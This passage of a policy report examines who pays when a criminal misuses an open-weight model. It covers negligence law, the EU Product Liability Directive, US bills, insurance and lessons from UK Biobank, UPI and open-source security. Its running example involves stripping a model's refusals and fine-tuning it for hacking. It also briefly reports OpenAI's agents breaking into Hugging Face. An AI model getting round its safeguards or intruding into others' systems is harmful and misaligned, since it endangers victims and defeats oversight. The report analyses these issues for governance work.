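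The hosting platform would have a strong defence in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that others provide. A company that ran the model for the criminal would have a weaker defence, because the model would produce new text on the company's own machines. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that Section 230's application to generative AI is still contested. In the EU, a host generally loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, so a platform that ignored reports about the hobbyist's file would have a weaker defence there.

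OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that run models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This duty would give victims a clearer standard to cite in court. It would also impose costs on companies that host open models, and some of those companies compete with OpenAI.

### The elements of negligence

Most claims against anyone but the criminal would be for negligence, meaning carelessness that the law treats as a wrong. The victim has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

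A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming someone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers owe this duty to their customers and may owe it to other people who use or interact with their products. A court would have to extend the duty to cover strangers who never used or interacted with a model but could foreseeably be hurt by its misuse.

Breach means failing to take reasonable care. In English law, professionals are usually not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, as long as the practice withstands logical scrutiny. A developer that published weights in early 2026 without a worst-case test could point out that almost all its rivals did the same. American courts give less weight to common practice. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs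 had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. An independent audit before release would be good evidence of care, but a court could still find the developer careless.

To prove causation, the victim must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another open model, and the pool operator that 70 GPU-hours cost perhaps $200 from a commercial provider, so refusing the grant would hardly have delayed the attack. Both are marginal-risk arguments, and they are strongest where substitutes are cheap and common.

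The damage also has to be of a kind that the law compensates, such as personal injury. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate financial losses from negligence when no person was injured and no property was damaged, and they differ on whether locked data counts as damaged property. The patient therefore has a better negligence claim than the hospitals, even though the hospitals lost nine times as much.

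### When skipping a test is careless

Judges sometimes assess breach by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Skipping the precaution looks negligent if:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of that loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars disagree about whether this formula defines negligence, but the formula shows what the parties would argue about.

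Suppose a $200,000 test would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.1 percentage point. The expected saving is 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million, which is five times the cost of the test. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Precaution | Cost | Possible loss | Cut in its chance | Expected saving | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests an altered copy before release | $200,000 | $1 billion | 0.1 point | $1 million | Yes |
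| Same test, if nine in ten attackers would use another model anyway | $200,000 | $1 billion | 0.01 point | $100,000 | No |
| Pool asks applicants about hacking and pathogens | $5,000 | $10 million | 0.1 point | $10,000 | Yes |
| Pool inspects every project's code and data | $500,000 | $10 million | 1 point | $100,000 | No |

The same test is only a tenth as valuable when similar models already exist. A court that accepted this reasoning would be hardest on the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability and lenient with everyone who followed. It could therefore hold nobody liable for a series of releases that each increased the risk slightly.

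The $1 million figure also assumes that the developer would withhold or repair a model that failed the test, since testing saves nothing if the developer would publish the weights anyway. The burden includes more than the auditor's bill. If testing delayed the release and cost legitimate users $2 million, it would no longer be worthwhile by this measure.

Nobody can measure a 0.1 percentage point change in the chance of a rare disaster, so each side at trial would bring an expert whose estimate supported its case. A developer that had written down its own estimate and reasons before release would be more credible than one that produced an estimate for the trial.

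### The criminal's deliberate choice

Courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime. In a British case from 1987, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided that the owner didn't have to pay the neighbours.

The result can differ when the defendant controlled the wrongdoer. In 1970, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe a duty of care to the owner of a yacht damaged by young offenders who had escaped while their guards slept. A pool operator has some similar control because it can stop a user's job and close the account. But the young offenders did their damage nearby while escaping, whereas the criminal attacked the hospitals later, from a home computer that the operator couldn't see.

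If control creates liability, operators might prefer to know less. An operator that ignores an alert looks worse in court than one that never set up alerts. Funders can reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of monitoring, so that an operator can't improve its legal position by choosing not to monitor.

A developer has no control over the criminal once the weights are public. It may also argue that a user who removes a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation, a defence that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses. Developers know that people routinely remove models' refusals, which weakens this defence. Many American courts hold that a third party's crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

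A victim might instead accuse the developer of knowingly helping criminals. Mexico made a similar claim against American gunmakers, and the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in June 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gunmakers aided and abetted illegal sales. Publishing a general coding model seems even further from aiding a particular crime, but the claim would be stronger against a developer that built and advertised a model for breaking into networks.

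### Proof without a traceable copy

This case is unusually easy to investigate because the operator of the public pool has account and usage records. If the police seize the home computer, experts can also compare the weights on it with the hobbyist's version.

If the criminal had done everything on private machines, investigators might have only the malware and the hospitals' damaged systems. A civil claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. Suppose experts think there is a 40% chance that the criminal used one developer's model, a 35% chance that it was another's and a 25% chance that it was a third's. The victim would lose against all three developers, even though one of their models was certainly used.

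California's Supreme Court relaxed this rule in 1980 for women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. That was reasonable because the companies sold the same drug. Open models differ in what they can do, and download counts don't show which ones criminals use.

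*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes assigning liability by examining how a person and an AI system planned an action together, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better where evidence of that planning is unavailable. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still need to know whom to sue.

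### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) creates a form of strict liability for defective products. A victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026. Member states must bring their own laws into line by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Models already on the market, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, remain under older rules.

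A recital (an explanatory passage in the law) reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* counts software as a product and a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but it does not count mere information as a product. A developer could therefore argue that a file of weights is information until someone builds a system around it. This argument seems weak when the weights come with code to run them, but courts have yet to decide.

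The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The hobbyist in the example probably qualifies. The original developer may not, because a supply can be commercial even when the product is free. If a company publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, the supply seems commercial. Supplying software in return for personal data can also be commercial, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. A university that releases a research model has a better claim to the exclusion, unless its licence is too restrictive to count as open source.

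Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes are excluded. The injured patient could therefore claim $1 million from a liable manufacturer, but the hospital group couldn't recover any of its $9 million. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable for harm to people but not for money an agent loses.

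| Party | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Developer with a commercial business | Manufacturer, if the weights count as software |
| Hobbyist | Excluded, unless the activity is commercial |
| Company that substantially modifies and sells the model | Manufacturer of the modified model |
| Platform that only stores free models | Probably not liable |
| Pool operator | Probably not liable, since it supplied computing rather than the model |

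The patient's hardest task would be to prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The developer could compare the model to a kitchen knife, which doesn't become defective when someone uses it in a stabbing. The developer could also argue that the defect arose after publication, when the hobbyist removed the refusals. The patient might reply that the model was already defective when it was published, because the developer knew how easily anyone could remove the refusals.

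The manufacturer can't use the second argument for software defects that remain within its control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. An open-weight developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it, so courts will have to decide whether being able to publish it is enough to count as control.

The directive's definition of a substantial modification could also penalise careful developers. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the danger and alters the product in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. A developer that tested copies of its model with the refusals removed has clearly foreseen that someone might remove them. If a company later does so, this developer may find it harder to shift responsibility to that company than a developer that never considered the possibility.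 Courts should avoid that reading if they can, because it would discourage worst-case tests.

Other provisions help the patient. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including test results, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may have to show only that the defect or its causal role is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. Once the patient has proved that a defect contributed to the injury, the criminal's part in the attack doesn't reduce what the developer owes.

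The hospitals would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted a new liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member considered the AI Act sufficient. The AI Act requires some developers to reduce risks, but its fines don't compensate a hospital. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

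### American courts and bills

American product liability law offers the patient less help. Most courts don't treat electronic data as a product under strict liability, according to Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. That ruling concerned the design of an app the company ran itself, so it is only a limited guide to how courts would treat published weights.

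Even where software counts as a product, liability for a defective design isn't fully strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that design claims have drifted back towards negligence, because the victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For an open-weight model, the alternative might be a model trained on filtered data. The developer would reply that filtering hasn't been shown to remove hacking skills without making a coding model less useful. Keeping the weights private would be safer, but a court might see that as a different product rather than a different design.

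American law generally limits a manufacturer's responsibility for misuse or later modifications that it could not reasonably foresee, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes. A developer can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, but less easily that a criminal will use public compute to train it further on specialist data.

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products nationwide. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous product. Developers would be strictly liable for dangerous products even if they had taken "all possible care", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims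 Against AI Developers*.

But the bill makes an exception for harm caused by a substantial modification. In the example, that could protect the developer from strict liability and leave the victims to seek compensation from only the criminal and the hobbyist. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section account, a deployer would also count as a developer if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. These rules put responsibility on the right people but do little to get victims compensated.

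The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. It hadn't become law by 3 August, when the legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse unless someone reintroduces them.

Congress considered several other proposals in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face:

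- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents liable, in both civil and criminal law, for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).
- Senators discussed a legal duty of care, with power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).
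- A House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for victims to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- Three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, not to victims.

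A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach may clarify the law on hacking by AI agents, but it won't establish what a victim can recover, because the plaintiff didn't ask for damages. The nonprofit LASST sued in California in September, asking the court to order OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's systems (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that negligence and product liability might already cover some AI harms, and recommended considering strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

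### Suing a public operator

People can sue a government only where it has agreed to be sued, a rule called sovereign immunity. The United States accepts many negligence claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but not claims based on strict liability. The Act also keeps immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement, such as how to divide a limited budget between security and extra chips.

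That protection doesn't cover an employee who ignores a fixed rule. In 1988, the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without safety data that the regulations required. By the same reasoning, failing to suspend an account when a binding rule required it might not be immune, while a decision not to inspect every user's code probably would be. The victim would still have to prove the rest of the negligence claim.

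The Act excludes independent contractors, and contractors run many of the federal laboratories that supply NAIRR's computing. The patient might therefore have to sue a contractor, which could have its own defences. British law has allowed negligence claims against the Crown since 1947, and a university that runs a public supercomputer isn't normally part of the Crown. In Britain, the patient would mainly struggle to establish a duty of care, because public bodies generally don't have to protect people from criminals unless they controlled the criminal, created the danger or took responsibility for the victim's safety.

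A public operator's duties should be limited to what it can realistically do. It should verify who holds an account, follow its own rules for sensitive projects, respond to serious alerts within a fixed time and keep the records that investigators need. It shouldn't have to guarantee that none of its users will commit a crime. Gomes lists liability for compute providers with poor due diligence as a way to counter export control evasion, and the same approach could apply to public operators if the required checks were clear.

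In the example, the operator would owe nothing if it had made those checks and the criminal had lied. If staff had ignored a colleague's report that the project was really about hacking, the case for compensation would be much stronger. A legislature could waive immunity for such failures up to a limit, say $10 million per incident. Without a limit, one bad grant could use up the money for everyone else's compute, and operators would respond by admitting only well-known institutions.

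### Fault, strict liability and shields

| Rule | Effect on safety effort | Effect on small developers | Effect on victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Rewards precautions that a court can see and judge | They can avoid paying by taking care, but the standard is unclear | They have to prove carelessness |
| Strict liability | Rewards all effective precautions, and discourages risky releases | One claim could bankrupt them | They need no proof of carelessness, but still need a solvent defendant |
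| Risk-tiered shield | Rewards passing a test, but little beyond it | Rules are predictable for low-risk models | They can't recover from a shielded developer |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Rewards independent evaluation of scheduled releases | Little direct effect | No change |

Strict liability gained support in late 2026. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares it with the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for anyone it hurts. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs with activities whose risks nobody can fully remove. A 1978 case suggests that strict liability could work even when criminals cause the harm. Alaska's Supreme Court held companies that stored explosives strictly liable after thieves blew up the storage site to hide a burglary.

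Courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities, though, and AI is now in everyday use. Strict liability is easier to justify for models above a defined level of hacking or biological capability than for every chatbot. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework of roughly this scope, covering companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

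Strict liability would probably discourage open releases more than closed ones, because a closed developer can charge customers to cover the risk, while an open developer earns nothing from most downloads. The rule works as intended if it leads a developer to withhold a dangerous model. But a developer might also withhold a useful model because nobody can predict what courts will decide, and the public would then lose the benefit without much gain in safety. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* raises this concern about open models that exceed legal thresholds, since courts and agencies disagree about what counts as reasonable care.

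A safe harbour could make developers' liability more predictable. Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, discussed one for open models based on certification and testing. A tiered version could protect developers of low-risk models from claims over other people's crimes. For more capable models, passing an independent audit could create a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could rebut, while developers of the most dangerous models would get no protection.

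A presumption is better than full immunity for models near the danger threshold, because a developer with immunity has little reason to act on problems found after the test. Any legal protection should lapse if the developer hid results or changed the model after the audit. It should cover only the developer that passed, not a company that later removes the safeguards.

In October 2026, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a "safe harbor" from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Leading American labs want this protection so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbor wouldn't shield them from claims over misuse.

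The trade could improve safety indirectly. Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from testing safety jointly and sharing information. But a fixed schedule creates pressure to pass models on time, and more open releases would give criminals more models to choose from. Neither the hospitals nor the patient would have a new source of compensation.

### Insurance and a compensation fund

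Liability only encourages care if the developer has enough money to lose. For example, the $200,000 test that cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.1 percentage point would save a developer with $5 million in assets only $5,000 in expectation, because the developer can't lose more than it has. That developer has a financial reason to skip the test even under strict liability. A company would need at least $200 million to lose for the test to break even. Kahn reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so even a well-known AI company may not be around to pay later claims.

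Compulsory insurance could help. If a developer had to carry $500 million of cover, the test would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $500,000, so the insurer could offer a discount larger than the cost of the test. Insurers might also require audits or refuse to cover a reckless release. But if the annual chance of a full payout were 0.2%, the premium would be at least $1 million a year, which a five-person firm couldn't afford. The requirement should therefore depend on how dangerous the model is.

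Insurers would struggle to set a price for covering misuse. They have few past claims to learn from, and one model could help criminals attack thousands of companies in the same week, so losses wouldn't be spread out as they are with house fires. American nuclear operators handle a similar problem by buying private insurance and sharing any accident costs above its limit. That works because the government licenses every reactor, but it can't easily make a foreign developer join an insurance scheme before uploading weights.

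A compensation fund is more useful when the attacker has no money or nobody can trace the model. British motor insurers fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when no liable party can pay, but only for people harmed by defective products.

Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, so a levy of two cents per GPU-hour would raise about $960,000. That would cover almost all of the cost of the patient's injury but less than a tenth of the total loss. Since most misuse happens outside public pools, a fair scheme would also collect from commercial cloud companies and large developers.

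A fund does little for safety if careful and careless companies pay the same. It could charge less for independently tested models and, after paying a victim, sue anyone who was at fault. It should pay for injuries before business losses, because a hospital group can buy cyber insurance and keep backups, while a patient can do little to prepare for an attack on the hospital.

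## Which arrangements from public digital systems transfer

The British fund for victims of uninsured drivers works partly because the state registers almost every car and can make the owner buy insurance. Nobody registers copies of an open-weight model, so a similar fund for AI would have fewer people to collect from. Other proposals for governing compute and open weights borrow from payment networks, medical databases, open-source software and shared pastures. Each has rules that have worked for years, but often because of a feature that a compute pool or a published model lacks.

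### A test for transfer

Five features matter most:

- **Excludable users:** someone can refuse a person access.
- **Revocable access:** someone can withdraw access after granting it.
- **Visible use:** someone can see what users do, at least in outline.
- **Bounded harm:** one user can do only limited damage before someone stops it.
- **Enforcement:** some body has the power and staff to act on a breach.

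A public compute pool has the first two features and usually the last. Its use is only partly visible, and the harm is not bounded whenever a user can leave with a copy of a dangerous model. Published weights lack the first four features, and although a regulator can fine the developer, it has little power over everyone else with a copy.

Few rules need all five features, so the test has to apply to each rule separately. Suspending a user requires revocable access, whereas a documentation standard only requires someone to check the documents. A rule that operates once, before release, can suit open weights even if it would be useless afterward, because the developer can still exclude everyone until publication.

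### India's identity and payment systems

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, that public and private services build on. The best-known example is Aadhaar, India's identity system, which has given a 12-digit number to more than a billion people. The agency in charge records each person's fingerprints, irises and photograph, and compares them with everyone else's so that nobody gets two numbers. A bank or ration shop can later send the agency a number and a fingerprint, and the agency says whether they match.

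The payment system, UPI, started in 2016. A customer links an app to a bank account and approves each payment with a PIN. The app passes the request to a central switch, run by a bank-owned company, and the switch sends the two banks instructions to move the money. Because all the apps use the same switch, customers of rival apps can pay one another.

UPI has all five features. Banks decide which apps to sponsor, the switch records every payment, and most people can send no more than ₹100,000 a day. India's central bank can also act against a participant. In early 2024, it barred Paytm's banking arm from taking new deposits after repeated breaches of its rules. Paytm's app kept working because other banks took over its connection to UPI, so the central bank could punish the company without cutting its customers off from UPI.

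That separation would be useful for compute pools. If several data centres accepted the same accounts and job formats, a funder could suspend a careless operator and move its users elsewhere. Open Cloud Compute, an Indian project, aims to connect many smaller data centres in roughly this way. Davies and Vipra class it as decentralised provision and note that nobody has yet tried the approach on a large scale. A yes-or-no identity check would also suit compute pools, since an operator could confirm who an applicant is without storing a copy of their passport.

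UPI's payment limit transfers badly to shared compute. The limit bounds the harm from a compromised account because a thief can steal only that much. A cap on GPU-hours doesn't bound harm in this way, because a harmful fine-tuning run can fit inside the smallest grant.

None of these rules works on downloaded weights, because people run the weights without going through a switch. A government could still apply the rules to companies that host open models. It could also require an identity check before download, although one leaked copy would let people get the weights without it.

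### The UN safeguards, and what critics of the analogy fear

In 2024, the United Nations published a voluntary framework of safeguards for digital public infrastructure. Its principles for governments include not excluding people, building in privacy from the start, and giving people a remedy when a system fails them. These principles suit compute pools well, because a pool's operator makes decisions about named people and can reverse them on appeal. Publishing model weights involves no such decisions, but if a welfare office uses an open model to assess claims, the safeguards should apply to the office.

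The UN had reason to put exclusion first. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran an experiment with fingerprint checks for subsidised food. The checks alone did not reduce fraud, and they left households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with about 10% less subsidised food. Losing computing time is much less serious than losing food, but in both cases an identity check can exclude honest people who lack the right paperwork. A pool that relies on university logins therefore needs another route for an independent researcher or a small foreign college.

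Using one ID number everywhere also raises a surveillance concern, because it allows someone to combine records that used to be separate. In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare but struck down a provision that let private companies demand it, and cut the time that the agency could keep authentication records from five years to six months. A single user number for all compute pools would help operators add up a scientist's grants and spot a large training run split across pools, but it would also create a record of everything the scientist had worked on. Operators could instead share only the totals of large grants and the names of suspended users, which would serve the safety purpose with far less data.

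A few vendors can also come to dominate public infrastructure. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than four-fifths of UPI payments. The company that runs UPI announced in 2020 that it would limit each app to 30% of payments, but it has repeatedly postponed the limit because enforcing it would mean turning away customers. A common standard lets people switch apps but doesn't ensure that they will. Compute is probably more vulnerable to this problem. Davies and Vipra point out that Nvidia's chips require Nvidia's own CUDA software, so a state-owned compute pool can still depend on one supplier. They warn that pools built specifically for AI may entrench monopolies unless governments also intervene in the market.

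### Controlled research data: dbGaP

Medical databases are a closer match for compute pools, because they also give researchers access to something valuable and potentially harmful. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a store of genetic and health data. A senior researcher submits an application describing a project, and an official at their institution co-signs it. A committee of government staff checks whether the project fits what the participants consented to. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher has to report and renew. Approved users can download the data to their institution's computers.

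Breaches have happened. In 2009, for example, a journal retracted a paper that had reported findings from dbGaP data before an embargo ended. Penalties like this are serious for scientists, because they need to keep working, but would not deter a criminal.

Committee review transfers easily to sensitive projects in a compute pool. It can also work for weights, but only before publication. Before 2008, NIH had put summary statistics from genetic studies online for anyone to use, believing that they could not reveal individuals. That year, researchers found a way to tell from such statistics whether a particular person's DNA was in a study. NIH moved the files behind its access controls within days, but it could not retrieve the copies already downloaded. Ten years later, it judged the risk small enough to make most of these statistics public again. A committee that approves a model for release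 could likewise make a reasonable decision that a new technique later overturns.

### UK Biobank and the Five Safes

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data from about 500,000 volunteers and shares it with researchers around the world. It uses the Five Safes, a set of questions that began at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. In a June report by its oversight committee, UK Biobank (2026) explains how it applied them. The right-hand column below shows what each question would mean for a compute pool.

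| Safe | UK Biobank's check | Equivalent in a compute pool |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Removes names and other identifying details | Ask about sensitive data and models that users bring in |
| Projects | Approves only health research in the public interest | Compare the stated purpose with the award |
| People | Vets researchers and screens them against sanctions lists | Know-your-customer checks |
| Settings | Sets security terms by contract and, since 2021, offers an online platform | Keep work on the operator's machines |
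| Outputs | Reviews publications | Inspect or test what leaves the pool |

UK Biobank let researchers download most data until 2024, when it moved nearly all new work to a platform where they could analyse participants' records but not download the original files. Researchers still had to export their results, and nobody checked whether a file labelled as results contained participants' records. The campaign group medConfidential pointed to the apparent lack of output checks in March 2026. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) notes that nobody independent had assessed the platform against the Five Safes.

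On 14 April, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered services such as help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records. UK Biobank traced these to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the hospital said someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank could not verify these explanations. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data from them.

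### What the breach says about secure rooms

Vetting could not have prevented at least two of these exports, because the people responsible had never been vetted. A compute pool that checks its users carefully has the same weakness, so it needs both multi-factor login, which UK Biobank had introduced after earlier alerts, and rules against lending accounts.

The breach also weakens the case for relying on monitoring instead of prevention. The company that runs the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened, and UK Biobank's own internet searches had missed the listings. UK Biobank then had to ask the company for old activity logs, which may be incomplete. A public compute pool that hires a private firm to run its machines should keep its own copy of the logs.

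Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the breach to argue that oversight should continue after approval. Such oversight is practical in a compute pool, but it was much less practical for data that UK Biobank had let institutions download. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the change in 2024, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted it. Some researchers had also accidentally put records online when they published their code. The contract still requires institutions to delete the data, but UK Biobank can't see whether they have.

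UK Biobank's record is evidence against letting approved researchers download dangerous models. The biobank had begun moving researchers off downloads before the breach, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called preventing downloads of participants' records the most important change. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests offering some frontier models as downloads to approved researchers only, citing dbGaP and UK Biobank as precedents. Özcan and colleagues, from the same think tank, also proposed this in 2025. The Centre also suggests sandboxes, which fit the evidence better.

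UK Biobank's record offers some support for verified downloads. It had served tens of thousands of researchers over 14 years and knew of no participant who had been identified without their own help. But this is weaker evidence that verified downloads would be safe for models, because a thief can use a capable hacking model at once but would still have to work out whom a set of unnamed health records describes.

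### Checking what leaves the room

An output check would have addressed the actual fault, but it is expensive. UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 350 researchers on its mailing list. It plans to automate most of the work in 2027.

In the meantime, the missing check disrupted everyone's work. Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) describes UK Biobank as independent of government, but it closed the platform at the government's request on 23 April. Jobs stopped halfway, and researchers worried about theses and grant deadlines. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, set out a phased reopening from September, at first without any downloads of results. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a user meeting on 16 December, still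 describes the reopening as staged.

Output checks would be harder for compute pools in one respect. A trained person can check a table of averages for individual records, but can't tell what a model does by reading its 70 billion weights. UK Biobank's committee warned that people might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. NIH told researchers in 2025 not to share generative models trained on its controlled data, for a similar reason. A pool would therefore have to test models, and it can't test everything.

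A shared compute pool could test only the models from projects in sensitive fields, such as virology or hacking, and let other users take their files out freely. Suppose the pool supports 2,000 projects a year, and 100 of them train or adapt a model in a sensitive field. If each test takes three days of staff time, testing would take 300 working days a year, less than two full-time posts. The check would miss people who lied about their field, but it would cover the projects where an honest researcher's mistake could do the most damage.

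Only part of UK Biobank's approval system is worth copying. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* describes how a research ethics committee approves the biobank as a whole, and the biobank then vets researchers itself. Individual projects therefore don't need a separate ethics review. But the approval from April 2021 wasn't due for review until April 2026, the month of the breach. Five years between reviews is too long for a compute pool, because open models can change a lot within months.

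### Open-source software

Open-source software is the usual precedent for open weights. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed group, maintains a standard for software, data and AI systems that governments can reuse. Its nine requirements include an open licence, clear ownership, good documentation and steps to protect privacy and prevent harm. The standard transfers well to weights because a reviewer can check most of these requirements from public documents, without controlling any users. It can help a health ministry avoid a model with unclear ownership. It is a poor guide to misuse, because a model can have an open licence and full documentation and still be good at breaking into networks. For compute pools, the standard suits the software that schedules jobs and manages accounts, which other countries could reuse.

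Software projects also share a way of handling security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who prepare a fix. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. The finder usually agrees to keep the details secret for a set time, often 90 days. After that, the finder publishes them whether or not a fix is ready, which pressures the maintainers to act on the report.

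Incident reporting transfers to compute pools almost unchanged. Operators run much of the same software, so one centre's report of a stolen account or a faulty scheduler can protect the others. Each centre can also repair its system for all its users.

Whether people who run released weights install a fix depends on whom the flaw harms. Software users generally want a fix because the flaw puts them in danger. A hospital that runs an open model is in the same position if outsiders can get the model to reveal patient records, so it will install a corrected version. But if the flaw is that anyone can remove the model's refusals, the person running the model benefits from it and will keep the old copy. The Centre for Future Generations argues more broadly that openness tends to improve software security through community review, but that this argument does not extend to weights because people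 can remove the safeguards. The argument still applies to weights when honest users want the flaw fixed.

A shared catalogue of model flaws would therefore be worth having, with some changes. People who find flaws could report them privately to the developer and the largest hosts, which can protect their own customers. The 90-day deadline makes less sense for a method of removing safeguards, since the developer can't fix the published copies and the method may work on other models too. The catalogue could record that the method exists and which models it affects, but leave out the instructions. Other developers would then know what to test before their next release.

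### What maintainers owe

People who maintain open-source software traditionally owe their users nothing, and most licences say that the software comes without warranty. This suits hobbyists but leaves important programs in the hands of tired volunteers. In 2024, an engineer noticed that remote logins were half a second slower than usual and traced the delay to a hidden back door in XZ, a common file-compression tool. Public source code alone had not protected XZ. Someone had spent more than two years making useful contributions until its maintainer trusted them with releases.

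The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places light duties on "stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they can't be fined. Companies that sell products have heavier duties, while volunteers who make no money from their software are largely outside the Act.

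A similar division would suit open weights. A foundation or company that publishes a widely used model could be required to name a security contact, sign its files, respond to reports and say how long it will issue corrected versions. These duties require an identifiable maintainer but no control over users. They would do little about a model altered by an anonymous hobbyist, and they should not replace testing before release. The operator of a compute pool should have greater duties than a steward, because it can still stop what its users are doing.

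### Rules for a shared pasture

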